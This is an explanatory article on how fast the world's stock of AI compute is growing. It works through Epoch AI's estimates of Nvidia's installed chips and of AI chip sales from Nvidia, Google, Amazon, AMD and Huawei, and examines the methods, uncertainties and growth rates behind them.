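# How fast the world's stock of AI compute is growing

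## What the AI compute stock is and how its growth is expressed

The AI compute stock is the combined computing power of all the world's chips used mainly for training, the long computation that produces an artificial intelligence model, and inference, the computation the model performs each time someone uses it. The research organization Epoch AI estimated that the installed stock of Nvidia chips grew by a factor of 2.3 a year from 2019 to 2024, doubling every ten months. It later estimated that sales of all major AI chips had grown by a factor of 3.3 a year since 2022, doubling every seven months.

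The stock matters because it puts a ceiling on what developers can do. Nobody can train a model that takes more arithmetic than the available chips will perform in the time available, and the industry as a whole cannot run more copies of its models at once than the world's chips can carry. In January 2026 Epoch's announcement of its sales database, *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, put the cumulative total at more than 15 million times the capacity of one Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. Suppose, purely for illustration, that one running copy of a model occupies eight H100s. Then 15 million of them can run just under 1.9 million copies, with nothing left over for training. (The total is nearly a year old, and the present one is a good deal larger.)

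### AI chips, FLOP/s and number formats

A neural network performs an enormous number of multiplications and additions, many of which do not depend on one another's results. An AI chip, or accelerator, has many small arithmetic units that perform such operations at the same time. The main families are Nvidia's data-center GPUs (graphics processing units, which descend from chips for drawing images on screens), Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium, AMD's Instinct and Huawei's Ascend. A leading chip costs tens of thousands of dollars and draws around 1,000 watts at full load, about as much as a countertop microwave, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*.

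One FLOP, a floating-point operation, is a single addition or multiplication on numbers with a fractional part. FLOP/s is the number of these a chip can do each second. The two are easy to confuse, but FLOP measures an amount of work and FLOP/s measures a speed, like kilometers and kilometers per hour. An H100 has a peak speed of about 2 × 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s on 8-bit numbers. A million H100s running at that peak for 100 days would do about 1.7 × 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP. Real jobs reach only part of the peak, a share called utilization, because chips spend time waiting for data and for each other. At 40% utilization, the same chips would do about 6.8 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP in 100 days.

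The number of operations a chip can do per second depends on how many bits it uses to store each number. A 16-bit number can take 65,536 distinct values, while an 8-bit number can take only 256. Neural networks work well with the coarser numbers, which need less circuitry and less movement of data. As a rough rule, halving the number of bits doubles the operations per second. The H100 can do about 990 trillion operations a second at 16 bits and about 1,980 trillion at 8. A FLOP/s figure without its number format can therefore be off by a factor of two. Common formats for AI have shrunk from 32 bits to 8 or 4, and Epoch AI sees little or no room for them to shrink further.

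### The H100-equivalent

Adding up a world of different chips requires a common unit. The usual one is the H100-equivalent, which Epoch AI defines by peak 8-bit speed:

H100-equivalents = number of chips × (peak dense 8-bit operations per second of the chip ÷ the same figure for the H100)

Google Cloud's *TPU7x (Ironwood)* lists a peak of 4,614 trillion 8-bit operations per second for Google's seventh-generation TPU, the TPU v7. Nvidia's product page lists 3,958 trillion for the H100, with an asterisk. The University of Tübingen's *H100*, a page for users of its computing cluster, explains that the asterisk means "with sparsity" and that the values are half as large without it. Sparsity is a mode in which the chip skips multiplications by zero, and it helps only when a model's numbers contain zeros in a suitable pattern. The H100's "dense" figure, which excludes sparsity, is 1,979 trillion.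 One TPU v7 therefore counts as 4,614 ÷ 1,979, or about 2.33 H100-equivalents, and a million of them count as 2.33 million. Dividing by the sparse figure instead would give 1.17 and halve the estimate of Google's capacity.

Calculating with 16-bit operations would give the same 2.33 here, because both chips run half as fast at 16 bits as at 8. Epoch prefers 8-bit because it believes the major laboratories now widely use 8-bit formats for both inference and training. Published evidence on training is more limited. Epoch AI's *Widespread adoption of new numeric formats took 3-4 years in past cycles* (2025) could identify the number format used in training for only 272 of 837 notable models. It described 8-bit training as just emerging, and on course to become standard around 2028 if it followed the path of the 16-bit formats. The two statements are compatible, since models near the frontier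 tend to adopt new formats early and their developers publish few technical details.

The conversion rates below follow from the unit counts and capacities in the sales data of Epoch AI.

| Chip | Designer | H100-equivalents per chip |
|---|---|---|
| H20 | Nvidia | 0.15 |
| A100 | Nvidia | 0.32 |
| Trainium2 | Amazon | 0.67 |
| H100 | Nvidia | 1 |
| TPU v7 | Google | 2.33 |
| B200 | Nvidia | 2.53 |

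With a spread this wide, a count of chips is nearly useless as a measure of capacity. Epoch estimates that in the first quarter of 2025 Nvidia sold about 362,000 H20s, a chip it had weakened to comply with US export rules for China, and about 329,000 H100s and H200s (the H200 is an H100 with more memory). Although Nvidia sold more H20s, they supplied about 54,000 H100-equivalents, a sixth as much capacity as the H100s and H200s.

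Whatever the number format, the unit measures chips' theoretical performance, and Epoch calls it an imperfect proxy. A chip that multiplies quickly but is slowed by its memory will perform below its rating, and Google Cloud's documentation warns that memory can be a bottleneck on the TPU v7 for some operations. Measures that account for memory and communication between chips can grow at a different rate. An analysis by Jason Li, which Epoch AI's *AI chips* page lists for November 2026, found that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, against 2.6 times for 8-bit compute.

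### Stock and additions

Published growth rates describe two different quantities, often in nearly the same words. The stock is the capacity of all the AI chips in existence at one date. Additions are the capacity of the chips that companies sell or install during a period such as a quarter or a year. A simple identity connects them:

stock this year = last year's stock − retirements + additions

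Retirements are the chips that fail or that their owners switch off. Dividing through by last year's stock gives the growth of the stock:

growth factor of the stock = 1 − (retirements ÷ last year's stock) + (additions ÷ last year's stock)

The stock's growth therefore depends on the size of additions relative to the existing stock. The formula does not include how those additions compare with the previous year's, so additions can rise sharply while the stock grows much less. All the numbers in the following table are invented, and the example assumes that no chips retire.

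| Year | Additions | Stock at year's end | Growth factor of additions | Growth factor of the stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 80 | – | – |
| 1 | 20 | 100 | – | 1.25 |
| 2 | 120 | 220 | 6.0 | 2.20 |
| 3 | 240 | 460 | 2.0 | 2.09 |
| 4 | 480 | 940 | 2.0 | 2.04 |
| 5 | 960 | 1,900 | 2.0 | 2.02 |

In year 2, additions rise sixfold, from 20 units to 120, but the stock grows only 2.2 times because it already held 100 units. From year 3 on, additions double every year and the stock's annual growth factor approaches 2. More generally, if the stock grows by a constant factor *g* each year and owners retire a constant share *r* of it, additions must equal (*g* − 1 + *r*) times last year's stock, so they also grow by *g*.

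Under steady growth, it therefore makes no difference whether an analyst measures the stock or the additions to it. After a shock it makes a large difference, and there was one recently. Epoch AI estimates that additions grew roughly sixfold in 2023 and about 2.5 times a year from 2024. Its figure of 3.3 times a year since 2022 comes from a trend line through quarterly sales, so it is a growth rate of additions, although Epoch's summary describes it as growth in "total available computing capacity".

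Retirements have little effect on the total when the stock is growing fast, because old chips are a small share of it by the time they fail. If owners had scrapped all 80 of the original units in the table by year 5, the stock would be 1,820 instead of 1,900, about 4% lower. For this reason, Epoch AI makes no deduction for retirements in its sales data. Its separate estimate of the Nvidia stock does subtract failed chips, assuming that a chip lasts five years on average.

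### Growth factors and doubling times

A growth factor is the number by which a quantity multiplies in a year. Growth of 2.5 times a year means that 100 becomes 250, an increase of 150%, often misstated as 250%. This is about 26% a quarter, compounded.

The doubling time expresses the same rate in months. If a quantity grows by a factor *g* in 12 months, it grows by *g*<sup>T/12</sup> in *T* months. Setting that equal to 2 and solving for *T* gives:

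doubling time in months = 12 × ln 2 ÷ ln *g*

For *g* = 2.5, the doubling time is 12 × 0.693 ÷ 0.916, or about 9 months. The last column of the next table shows the total growth over five years at each rate.

| Growth factor per year | Increase per year | Doubling time | Multiple after five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.58 | 58% | 18 months | 10 |
| 2.3 | 130% | 10 months | 64 |
| 2.5 | 150% | 9 months | 98 |
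| 3.3 | 230% | 7 months | 391 |
| 5 | 400% | 5 months | 3,125 |

Doubling times make fast growth rates look more alike than they are. A stock that doubles every seven months grows about 3.3x a year, while one that doubles every ten months grows about 2.3x. If both start at the same size, the faster-growing stock is about six times as large after five years, so the dispute over which rate is right matters a lot for projections.

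The growth factor also determines how much of the compute sold is not yet running. Epoch's sales data cover chips ready for installation, which may not yet be running in a data center, and its model of the Nvidia stock assumes three months between sale and first use. With that delay, the compute running today is what buyers had received three months ago. If the stock grows 2.5 times a year, that is about 20% less than they have received by now. A constant delay does not change the growth rate.

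### Where the figures come from

Every figure for the world's stock of AI chips, or for additions to it, is an estimate inferred from indirect evidence. No register of the chips exists, and the companies that design them do not disclose unit sales for most products and periods.

Revenue is the most important kind of data. An analyst divides the revenue from a type of chip by its average price to get the number of chips, then multiplies by the conversion rate to get H100-equivalents. The price is usually the weakest part of the estimate. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes an unusually good check on the price of Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in late 2025 that the company had sold 4 million Hopper chips outside China for $100 billion, which implies $25,000 each. Google buys its TPUs through the chip company Broadcom, so the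 TPU estimate starts from Broadcom's AI revenue and a model of what each TPU costs to make. For Huawei, Epoch relies on outside analysts' volume estimates.

The stock can also be estimated from known data centers. You, Somala and Edelman (2025), in *AI Chip Sales Documentation*, estimated Amazon's total number of Trainium2 chips from two campuses that serve the AI developer Anthropic and together held about 1.3 million of them. They judged that this was around half of the total, which they put at 2.5 million, with a range of 2 to 3 million. Epoch's current method relies mainly on a figure that Amazon has since disclosed. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) assembled a dataset of over 500 clusters, groups of chips that work together as one machine. Such lists show where some chips are in use, but they miss many others. Epoch AI found that the clusters it knew of accounted for only about 20%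 of Nvidia's chip revenue, and it used the revenue to scale up for the rest.

In most of Epoch's 90% intervals for sales, the upper bound is about twice the lower bound. Growth rates are less affected by errors than levels are, because a constant percentage error cancels out. An analyst who misses 30% of the chips every year still gets the growth factor exactly right. Errors that change over time do distort it. If the analyst misses 30% of the stock at the start but, with better data, only 10% three years later, they will estimate a growth factor of 2.5 a year when the true factor is 2.3.

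## The installed stock of Nvidia chips, 2017 to 2024

In February 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the installed stock of Nvidia data-center chips had a total computing power of 3.9 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP/s at the end of 2024 (90% interval 3.6 to 4.7 × 10<sup>21</sup>), equal to about 4 million H100s. It estimated that this total had grown by a factor of 2.3 a year since 2019 (interval 2.2 to 2.5), doubling every 9 to 10.5 months. The figures are for 16-bit arithmetic and exclude Nvidia's gaming graphics cards, though some people run AI models on them.

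### From revenue to FLOP/s

Nvidia publishes its data-center revenue every quarter, but not how many chips of each model it sold. Epoch fills the gap with its dataset of AI clusters, which lists the type and number of chips in each cluster and the date it began operating. The revenue gives the amount of money spent, and the clusters indicate what the money bought. For each quarter, the calculation runs as follows:

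1. Take Nvidia's data-center revenue and assume that 80% of it paid for AI chips and the rest for networking equipment.
2. Move that spending forward by three months, to allow for the time between a chip's sale and its first use.
3. Find the clusters in the dataset that began operating in the quarter, and work out what their chips cost. Each model starts at its list price and loses 30% a year, which fits reports that A100s and H100s sold for about half their original price after two years.
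4. Divide the chip spending from step 1 by the cost from step 3. The clusters in the dataset account for only about 20% of spending, so the ratio is typically around 5. Multiply the number of chips of each model by it.
5. Multiply each model's estimated number of chips by its peak 16-bit FLOP/s, and add the result to the running total.
6. Subtract the chips that have probably failed by then, given an average life of five years.

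In an example with invented numbers, Nvidia's data-center revenue for a quarter is $10 billion, of which $8 billion is for chips. The dataset's new clusters contain 20,000 H100s at $30,000 each and 40,000 A100s at $10,000 each, for a total of $1 billion. Chip revenue is 8 times that total, so multiplying both chip counts by 8 gives an estimate of 160,000 H100s and 320,000 A100s. Each A100 counts as 0.32 of an H100, so the quarter adds about 262,000 H100-equivalents.

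The steps reduce to one formula:

capacity added = spending on chips × (FLOP/s of the clusters in the dataset ÷ cost of their chips)

The fraction on the right is the computing power that a dollar bought. It depends only on the mix of chips in the dataset's clusters, so a dataset that misses 80% of the world's clusters can still give the right answer if the missing clusters have the same mix.

Epoch then fitted an exponential curve to the running total. It calculated the intervals by bootstrapping, repeating the calculation on 500 random variants of the cluster dataset in which some clusters appear more than once and others not at all. The spread of the 500 results shows how much the answer depends on which clusters happen to be in the dataset, but not how much it depends on the 80%, the 30% or the three months, because those were the same in every run.

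### Growth from year to year

The table adds up Epoch's figures for the separate chip generations at the end of each year. The H100-equivalents are at 16 bits.

| End of year | Stock (FLOP/s) | H100-equivalents | Growth factor over the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 2.8 × 10<sup>18</sup> | 2,800 | – |
| 2018 | 2.6 × 10<sup>19</sup> | 26,000 | 9.4 |
| 2019 | 5.4 × 10<sup>19</sup> | 55,000 | 2.1 |
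| 2020 | 1.4 × 10<sup>20</sup> | 140,000 | 2.5 |
| 2021 | 3.3 × 10<sup>20</sup> | 340,000 | 2.4 |
| 2022 | 8.5 × 10<sup>20</sup> | 860,000 | 2.6 |
| 2023 | 1.4 × 10<sup>21</sup> | 1.4 million | 1.7 |
| 2024 | 3.9 × 10<sup>21</sup> | 3.9 million | 2.7 |

From the end of 2018 to the end of 2024, the stock grew about 150-fold, or 2.3-fold a year, the same rate as the fitted curve. Growth was fairly steady from 2020 to 2022, at about 2.5-fold a year. In 2023 the stock grew only 1.7-fold, which is hard to reconcile with Epoch's later finding that additions rose about sixfold that year. The 9.4-fold growth shown for 2018 is a poor guide to growth in the world's stock, for reasons given below, and Epoch's growth rate excludes it.

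### Sensitivity tests

Epoch repeated the calculation with different assumptions, changing one at a time.

| Change | Growth factor per year | Stock at the end (FLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|
| None (main estimate) | 2.3 | 3.9 × 10<sup>21</sup> |
| Prices fall by 10% to 40% a year instead of 30% | 2.3 to 2.4 | 3 to 5 × 10<sup>21</sup> |
| Chips start work one or six months after sale | 2.3 to 2.4 | 3 to 5 × 10<sup>21</sup> |
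| Largest cluster of each quarter left out | 2.4 | 4 × 10<sup>21</sup> |
| Chips last three years on average | 2.3 | 3 × 10<sup>21</sup> |
| Chips last nine years on average | 2.3 | 4 × 10<sup>21</sup> |
| Data grouped by year instead of by quarter | 2.1 | 4 × 10<sup>21</sup> |

Prices and delays change the total a good deal but hardly affect the growth rate, because the resulting errors are about the same every year and mostly cancel. Leaving out the largest clusters has little effect because revenue still determines the total spending.

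Of the tests, grouping the data by year changes the growth estimate most, lowering it from 2.3 to 2.1 times per year. That is outside Epoch's 90% interval of 2.2 to 2.5, and over five years it means 41-fold growth instead of 64-fold. Epoch considers the change minor and takes it as a sign that quarterly data are good enough. Several of the tests also put the total outside its interval of 3.6 to 4.7 × 10<sup>21</sup>. The published intervals are therefore too narrow to cover all the uncertainty.

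Epoch argued that the share of revenue coming from chips had stayed between 70% and 90%, so errors would be small, and it did not rerun the calculation with a different share. Other figures mostly support this range. *The Embiggening Bite That GPUs Take Out Of Datacenter Compute*, a May 2017 trade article in The Next Platform, put Nvidia's Tesla data-center chips at about 75% of data-center revenue in the quarter that ended in January 2017. Nvidia has since begun to publish the split, and its *Segment Information* implies that computing products made up 82% of data-center revenue in fiscal 2024 and 89% in fiscal 2025, which ended in January 2025. The share was 92% in the last quarter of fiscal 2025, according to Nvidia's *CFO Commentary on Fourth Quarter and Fiscal 2025 Results*. That is above Epoch's range, but with a three-month delay those chips would not have been in use until 2025. Using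 the published shares instead of 80% would raise the end-2024 stock by about 5% and the growth rate by about 1%.

### Uneven coverage of clusters

None of the tests checks the most important assumption, that the missing clusters contain the same mix of chips as the ones in the dataset. There is good reason to doubt it, because Epoch AI estimates that the dataset covers 20% to 37% of all H100s but only 12% of A100s and about 2% of the chips Nvidia designed for sale in China. The Nvidia estimate depends on shares by chip type. *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, the paper that introduced the dataset, does not analyze these shares because its authors thought the uneven coverage would distort them.

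The size of the resulting error depends on how much the chips differ in computing power per dollar. If the dataset included H100s twice as often as A100s in the hypothetical quarter above, the real mix would be four A100s for every H100 instead of the two in the dataset, and the $8 billion would have bought about 260,000 H100-equivalents instead of 262,000. The error is under 1% because, at those prices, both chips offer nearly the same computing power per dollar. If A100s cost $15,000, the method would overestimate the quarter's additions by 8%.

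The weakened chips for China are a bigger problem. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* cites a report of about a million H20s, each with 0.15 times the computing power of an H100, but its analysis includes none of them. If an H20 sold for half the price of an H100 (an assumption for illustration), a million H20s brought in as much revenue as 500,000 H100s. An estimate that attributed this revenue to other chips would count up to 500,000 H100-equivalents instead of 150,000. The excess is about 9% of the end-2024 stock. If all of it fell in 2024, removing it would lower that year's growth factor from 2.7 to 2.5.

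Second-hand chips can also inflate the total, because a chip may enter the dataset again when a new owner installs it. Epoch thinks the effect is small. If owners keep their chips for three years before selling them, the chips they sell come from a stock that was about 12 (2.3<sup>3</sup>) times smaller than the present one, so second-hand chips make up less than a twelfth of the total.

Counts of chips produced offer a rough check on Epoch's estimate of 3.9 million H100-equivalents. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* gathered public estimates of production through the end of 2024: 2.5 to 4.5 million H100s and H200s, 1.5 to 3 million A100s and 1 million H20s. Together these equal 3.1 to 5.6 million H100-equivalents. Epoch's figure is within that range, and it should be toward the lower end because some of the chips produced were not yet in use.

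Even professional counts of units are uncertain. *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026) lowered its estimates of past electricity use partly because the market research firm IDC had reduced its figures for GPU shipments in 2023 and 2024. Like Epoch, IDC estimates the number of chips from revenue, by modeling prices and the mix of products. Agreement between such counts and Epoch's estimate is weaker evidence than it looks, because both can make the same mistake about prices.

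### Chips from other companies

The estimate covers only Nvidia chips, so its growth rate matches the world's only if the stock of other chips grew equally fast. Epoch warns that Google's TPUs may provide as much computing power as all of Nvidia's chips. If they did at the end of 2024, but their computing power had grown by a factor of only 1.8 a year since the start of 2019, the combined Google and Nvidia stock would have grown by a factor of 1.95 a year, well below Nvidia's 2.3. If Google's stock had instead grown faster than Nvidia's, the combined rate would be above 2.3. The cluster dataset is too incomplete to show how fast the stock of other chips grew, as it covers less than 4% of TPUs and very few of the chips that Amazon, Microsoft and Meta design for themselves.

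The omission also partly explains why the total here, 4 million H100-equivalents, is lower than the more than 15 million in Epoch AI's January 2026 announcement. That figure added up sales by five companies and included about one more year of sales.

### Growth before 2019

Epoch's series begins in 2012, but the stock is zero until 2017. The only earlier chip in the series, Nvidia's K20, adds nothing to the total, presumably because it had no dedicated 16-bit arithmetic. In the first quarter of 2017 the stock consists entirely of Volta chips, although Nvidia did not announce Volta until May of that year. Pascal, the previous generation, first appears in the second quarter. At the end of 2017 the stock was 2.8 × 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP/s. Summit, the US government machine that was the leading supercomputer in January 2019, exceeded that by itself, with 27,648 Volta chips and a combined speed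 of about 3.5 × 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP/s.

The ninefold growth in 2018 mostly reflects where the series starts, but part of it is real. Volta was the first generation with tensor cores, circuits that multiply whole blocks of numbers at once, and its 16-bit speed was about six times that of Pascal.

The underlying data are thin. Epoch began collecting data on clusters systematically only from 2019, and for earlier years it aimed to find only the 20 largest. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* therefore leaves the years before 2019 out of its growth rates. The paper also lists several machines from 2017 and 2018 that were far larger than the later trend would suggest. It leaves open whether these were the largest in the world until 2021 or whether the dataset had missed bigger ones.

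Evidence from outside the dataset shows that the number of chips was growing, but does not give a reliable rate. According to The Next Platform, Nvidia sold 6,000 Tesla chips in 2008 and had sold 450,000 in total by the spring of 2015, a growth rate of about 1.9 times a year. The site guessed that the total would reach a million by the spring of 2018, which would mean growth of only 1.3 times a year since 2015. In another article, it reported that Tesla revenue rose 53% in fiscal 2015, from $183 million the year before. By its figures, quarterly sales were nearly flat between the spring of 2014, at $57 million, and the end of fiscal 2016, at $60 million, then jumped to an estimated $222 million a year later. That jump does not fit a slowdown in the number of chips unless their average price rose steeply.

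Supercomputer rankings are even less informative about AI. R&D World reported in November 2015 that the number of machines with Nvidia Tesla chips among the world's 500 fastest had grown by nearly 50% a year for five years, to 70. But that figure counts machines regardless of their size, and the ranking measures their speed at 64-bit arithmetic for scientific work.

Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (2024), which relies on IDC's data, shows that GPU shipments to US data centers were roughly flat from 2017 to 2019, at half a million a year or less, and grew rapidly from 2021. The stock could still have grown quickly while shipments were flat, because it was small and each new chip was faster than the last. But flat shipments make it unlikely that the growth of 2.3x a year found for 2019 to 2024 had begun much earlier. Smith and colleagues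 estimate that almost all of the 16.3 million servers in US data centers in 2018 were conventional, while 4.2 million of the 30.9 million in 2024 had AI chips.

The weak early data also affect the growth rate since 2019, because the curve starts from them. Epoch's starting point may be too low, because Epoch counts older chips as zero and converts revenue to chip counts at list prices, even though government laboratories were among the main buyers. Summit's owner paid close to half price for its GPUs, according to reporting cited in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, so the same revenue would represent about twice as many. If the stock at the start of 2019 was double Epoch's figure and later additions were the same, a curve fitted to the quarterly totals would give growth of about 2.1 times a year instead of 2.3.

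## Sales of all major AI chips since 2022

Epoch AI's database of AI chip sales includes chips from companies other than Nvidia, which the Nvidia estimate left out. For each chip model and calendar quarter, it gives the estimated number of units sold and their capacity in H100-equivalents at 8 bits. The totals below are sums of the figures in the late January 2026 edition.

| Company | First quarter covered | Sales to late 2025 (million H100-equivalents) | Share |
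|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Q1 2022 | 11.4 | 63% |
| Google | Q4 2022 | 3.1 | 17% |
| Amazon | Q1 2024 | 1.9 | 10% |
| AMD | Q1 2024 | 1.0 | 6% |
| Huawei | Q1 2024 | 0.7 | 4% |
| Total | | 18.1 | 100% |

### How Epoch estimates each company's sales

Epoch AI estimates Nvidia's chip sales by dividing the company's revenue from computing products among chip models, based on what executives said on earnings calls, and then converting each model's share into a number of chips. In the quarter that ended in January 2025, for instance, Nvidia earned $11 billion from its new Blackwell generation. At about $37,000 a chip, that is nearly 300,000 B200s. About 70% of the quarter fell in 2024, so about 210,000 of those chips belong to the last calendar quarter of 2024. Epoch's figure is 201,000, partly because it deducts a few percent for software and cloud services. This method avoids the main weakness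 of the earlier Nvidia estimate, which depended on which clusters were in a dataset.

Nvidia's disclosures provide a check on Epoch AI's model. Besides the 4 million Hopper chips, Nvidia's chief executive reported 3 million Blackwell chips shipped outside China by October 2025. (His slide gave 6 million Blackwells because he counted the two pieces of silicon in each package separately.) The model estimates 4.3 million Hoppers and 2.54 million Blackwells. In H100-equivalents, the disclosed figures come to about 11.6 million and the model's to 10.7 million, a difference of 8%. The Hopper count is a weaker test of the model because Epoch AI adjusted its assumptions to bring that count closer to Nvidia's. According to Epoch AI's *Changelog*, fixing a bug in the code had pushed the Hopper count above Nvidia's figure, and Epoch then raised its price assumptions slightly to bring the count back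 down. The Blackwell count is a better test, and the model's is about 15% below Nvidia's.

Google's TPUs require a longer chain of inference. Broadcom, which supplies them, had $12.2 billion of AI chip revenue in fiscal 2024. Epoch AI takes 65% to 70% of that as revenue from custom AI chips, subtracts about $1 billion that Meta spent, and attributes the remaining $7 to $7.5 billion to TPUs. It estimates the price of each model from its manufacturing cost and Broadcom's profit margin:

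price = manufacturing cost ÷ (1 − gross margin)

A TPU v6e costs about $1,750 to make, so at a margin of 57% Google pays around $4,100.

The most uncertain step is estimating which TPU versions the money bought. A billion dollars buys about 370,000 of the older v5e, equivalent to 74,000 H100s, or 244,000 of the v6e, equivalent to 226,000 H100s, so misdating the changeover by a few months greatly changes the capacity estimate. In January 2026, Epoch AI consulted experts and revised its assumptions about the changeovers and Broadcom's margins. The revision raised its estimate of the number of TPUs by 5% and of their total capacity by 36%.

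AMD reports revenue from its AI chips together with revenue from its server processors. The best figure available for the AI chips alone is AMD's statement that they brought in more than $5 billion in 2024. For 2025, Epoch AI has to guess the AI chips' share of data-center revenue, and it puts that share at 25% to 40% in the second quarter.

Epoch has no revenue model for Huawei and relies on outside analysts, who disagree. Estimates of 2025 production of the Ascend 910C, Huawei's leading chip, range from about 300,000 (Bloomberg) to 653,000 (the research firm SemiAnalysis), while the US Commerce Department estimated 200,000 for all Ascend chips combined. Epoch chose about 600,000 for the 910C because SemiAnalysis gave by far the most detail. It warns readers not to take its Huawei intervals "too literally".

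Epoch AI is least confident about Amazon. In its February 2026 earnings report, Amazon put the number of Trainium2 chips at 1.4 million, well below the 2.5 million estimated by You and colleagues. Epoch AI adopted Amazon's figure in March. The change removes about 0.74 million H100-equivalents from the table above, or 40% of Amazon's total.

The database omits AI chips designed by Meta, Microsoft, Intel and startups such as Cerebras. Epoch AI thinks all the omitted chips together probably make up less than 10% of the world's AI computing power, though it says its research on most of these companies is limited. It has since added the Chinese company Cambricon, which sold 110,000 of its leading chips in 2025, equal to only about 29,000 H100s in computing power.

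### The total so far

The Trainium2 cut lowers the late January table's total from 18.1 million to 17.3 million H100-equivalents, which is still consistent with the "more than 15 million" in Epoch AI's launch announcement. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index gave 17.1 million.

The latest total in Epoch AI's documentation is about 20 million H100-equivalents sold through the end of 2025. Most of the increase over the January table comes from the last quarter of 2025, which was incomplete in that table because Nvidia's data ended on October 26, Google's on November 2 and AMD's in September. Subtracting sales through 2024 leaves about 13 million H100-equivalents sold in 2025, almost twice as much as in the previous three years together.

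### Growth of 3.3 times a year since 2022

Epoch AI's January 2026 estimate of 3.3 times a year has a 90% interval of 2.7 to 4.1, and the doubling time of seven months has one of 6 to 8. Epoch obtained the rate by fitting a straight line to the logarithm of quarterly sales:

ln(sales in quarter *t*) = *a* + *bt*

growth factor per year = *e*<sup>4*b*</sup>

The fit measures additions, not the total capacity in Epoch's announcement. Companies that enter partway through are also a problem for the fit. The next table gives sales in selected quarters, in thousands of H100-equivalents.

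| Quarter | Nvidia | Google | AMD, Huawei and Amazon | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q2 2022 | 71 | – | – | 71 |
| Q4 2022 | 77 | 14 | – | 91 |
| Q2 2023 | 212 | 33 | – | 245 |
| Q4 2023 | 450 | 84 | – | 534 |
| Q1 2024 | 571 | 121 | 232 | 925 |
| Q3 2024 | 832 | 183 | 346 | 1,361 |
| Q1 2025 | 1,699 | 440 | 579 | 2,718 |
| Q3 2025 | 2,373 | 796 | 722 | 3,892 |

AMD, Huawei and Amazon sold AI chips before 2024, but the database counts those sales as zero. All three first appear in the first quarter of 2024, with 25% of the capacity sold. Recorded total sales rise by 73% in that quarter, while sales by Nvidia and Google rise by 30%.

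Epoch AI did not correct for this, saying that the three companies accounted for "less than 10% of total chip production as of 2024Q1". That is true of cumulative sales since 2022, of which they made up 9%. But the trend line goes through quarterly sales, and their share in that quarter was 25%. That share is too high, because Epoch had only annual estimates for Amazon's chips in 2024 and split them equally among the quarters. The January table therefore includes 125,000 Trainium2s in the first quarter of 2024, although Amazon launched the chip late that year. Without them, the three companies' share is still 18%.

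Repeating the fit with different parts of the table shows how much the missing data matter.

| Sales included in the fit | Growth factor per year |
|---|---|
| Nvidia, Q1 2022 to Q3 2025 | 3.3 |
| Nvidia and Google, same period | 3.5 |
| All five companies, same period | 3.9 |
| All five companies, with the incomplete Q4 2025 | 3.4 |

The late entry of AMD, Huawei and Amazon raises the growth factor from 3.5 to 3.9. The fit would give 3.5 if the three companies had held a steady 25% of sales before 2024, and 3.9 would be right if they had sold nothing before then, so the true factor is probably somewhere between.

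Epoch's published rate is lower than either, probably because of the incomplete last quarter. That quarter contains about one month of Nvidia's sales and none of AMD's, so sales appear to collapse, which pulls down the end of the fitted line. Epoch's description of the fit does not mention leaving the quarter out, and its published interval also suggests that it was included. The interval is 3.6 to 4.2 with only the complete quarters and 2.9 to 4.0 with the incomplete one added, which is much closer to Epoch's 2.7 to 4.1. The two errors largely cancel, so 3.3 is a reasonable, slightly low estimate of how fast sales grew over the period.

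### Growth of 2.5 times a year since 2024

That growth was uneven, which a straight line doesn't show. Sales rose slowly in 2022, increased almost sixfold between the last quarter of 2022 and the last quarter of 2023, and then grew more slowly. Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026) separately estimated the growth rate since 2024 at about 2.5 times a year, or a doubling every nine months.

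Most of the drop from 3.3 to 2.5 times a year between the two announcements comes from the later starting date, which leaves out the surge of 2023, rather than from a slowdown during 2026. A line through the January table from the first quarter of 2024 to the third quarter of 2025 already gives 2.7 times a year. The newer estimate also avoids the problem of late entrants, since all the large companies are in the data from its first quarter.

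The equal split of Amazon's annual figures still makes early 2024 look somewhat too large and growth since then too slow. Counting all of the January table's 2024 Trainium2s in that year's last quarter would raise the rate from 2.7 to 2.9. The true rate since 2024 may therefore be a little above 2.5, depending on how Epoch now spreads those sales over the year.

Epoch AI found signs that growth had slowed further since 2024, but they were not statistically significant. It suggested that the apparent slowdown might reflect a lull between chip generations, as Nvidia had begun shipping its next generation, Rubin, but had recorded no Rubin revenue by the end of its fiscal quarter ending in July 2026.

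The arrival of Blackwell makes this explanation plausible. In the second and third quarters of 2024, the capacity Nvidia sold grew by about 20% a quarter, below the 26% needed to grow 2.5 times a year. In the fourth quarter, when Blackwell went on sale, it grew by 49%. Data ending in the third quarter would therefore have shown a slowdown just before it reversed. Rubin sales in late 2026 should show whether the current slowdown is also temporary.

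### The doubling of TPU shipments in 2026

Broadcom's shipments of Google's TPUs doubled to 2 million H100-equivalents between its second and third fiscal quarters of 2026, the latter ending in early August, according to Josh You's *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*. The number of chips rose by about 65%, to roughly 800,000, and the rest of the increase came from a shift to more powerful chips. Broadcom's chief executive said that the company had delivered the TPU v7 "in high volume" to Google and Anthropic and had begun production shipments of its successor, the TPU 8i, according to Constellation Research's *Broadcom reports strong Q3, sees AI chip revenue accelerating in Q4*.

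Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) wrote in *The Epoch Brief* that the doubling helped sustain the overall growth rate. Shipments would grow 16-fold in a year if they doubled every quarter, but one quarter is weak evidence of a trend. The January table lists TPU sales of 0.63 million H100-equivalents in the second quarter of 2025 and 0.80 million in the third, so 2 million is around three times the level of a year earlier. The doubling also followed a weak stretch, since the preceding quarter's 1 million was only about 25% more than Google bought in the third quarter of 2025.

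Broadcom's chief executive also mentioned a first custom chip for OpenAI and a version of the next TPU from another supplier, MediaTek. An estimate that attributes most of Broadcom's custom-chip revenue to Google and bases its TPU count on Broadcom alone will need more corrections as such chips reach large volumes.

### A cross-check on the Nvidia stock

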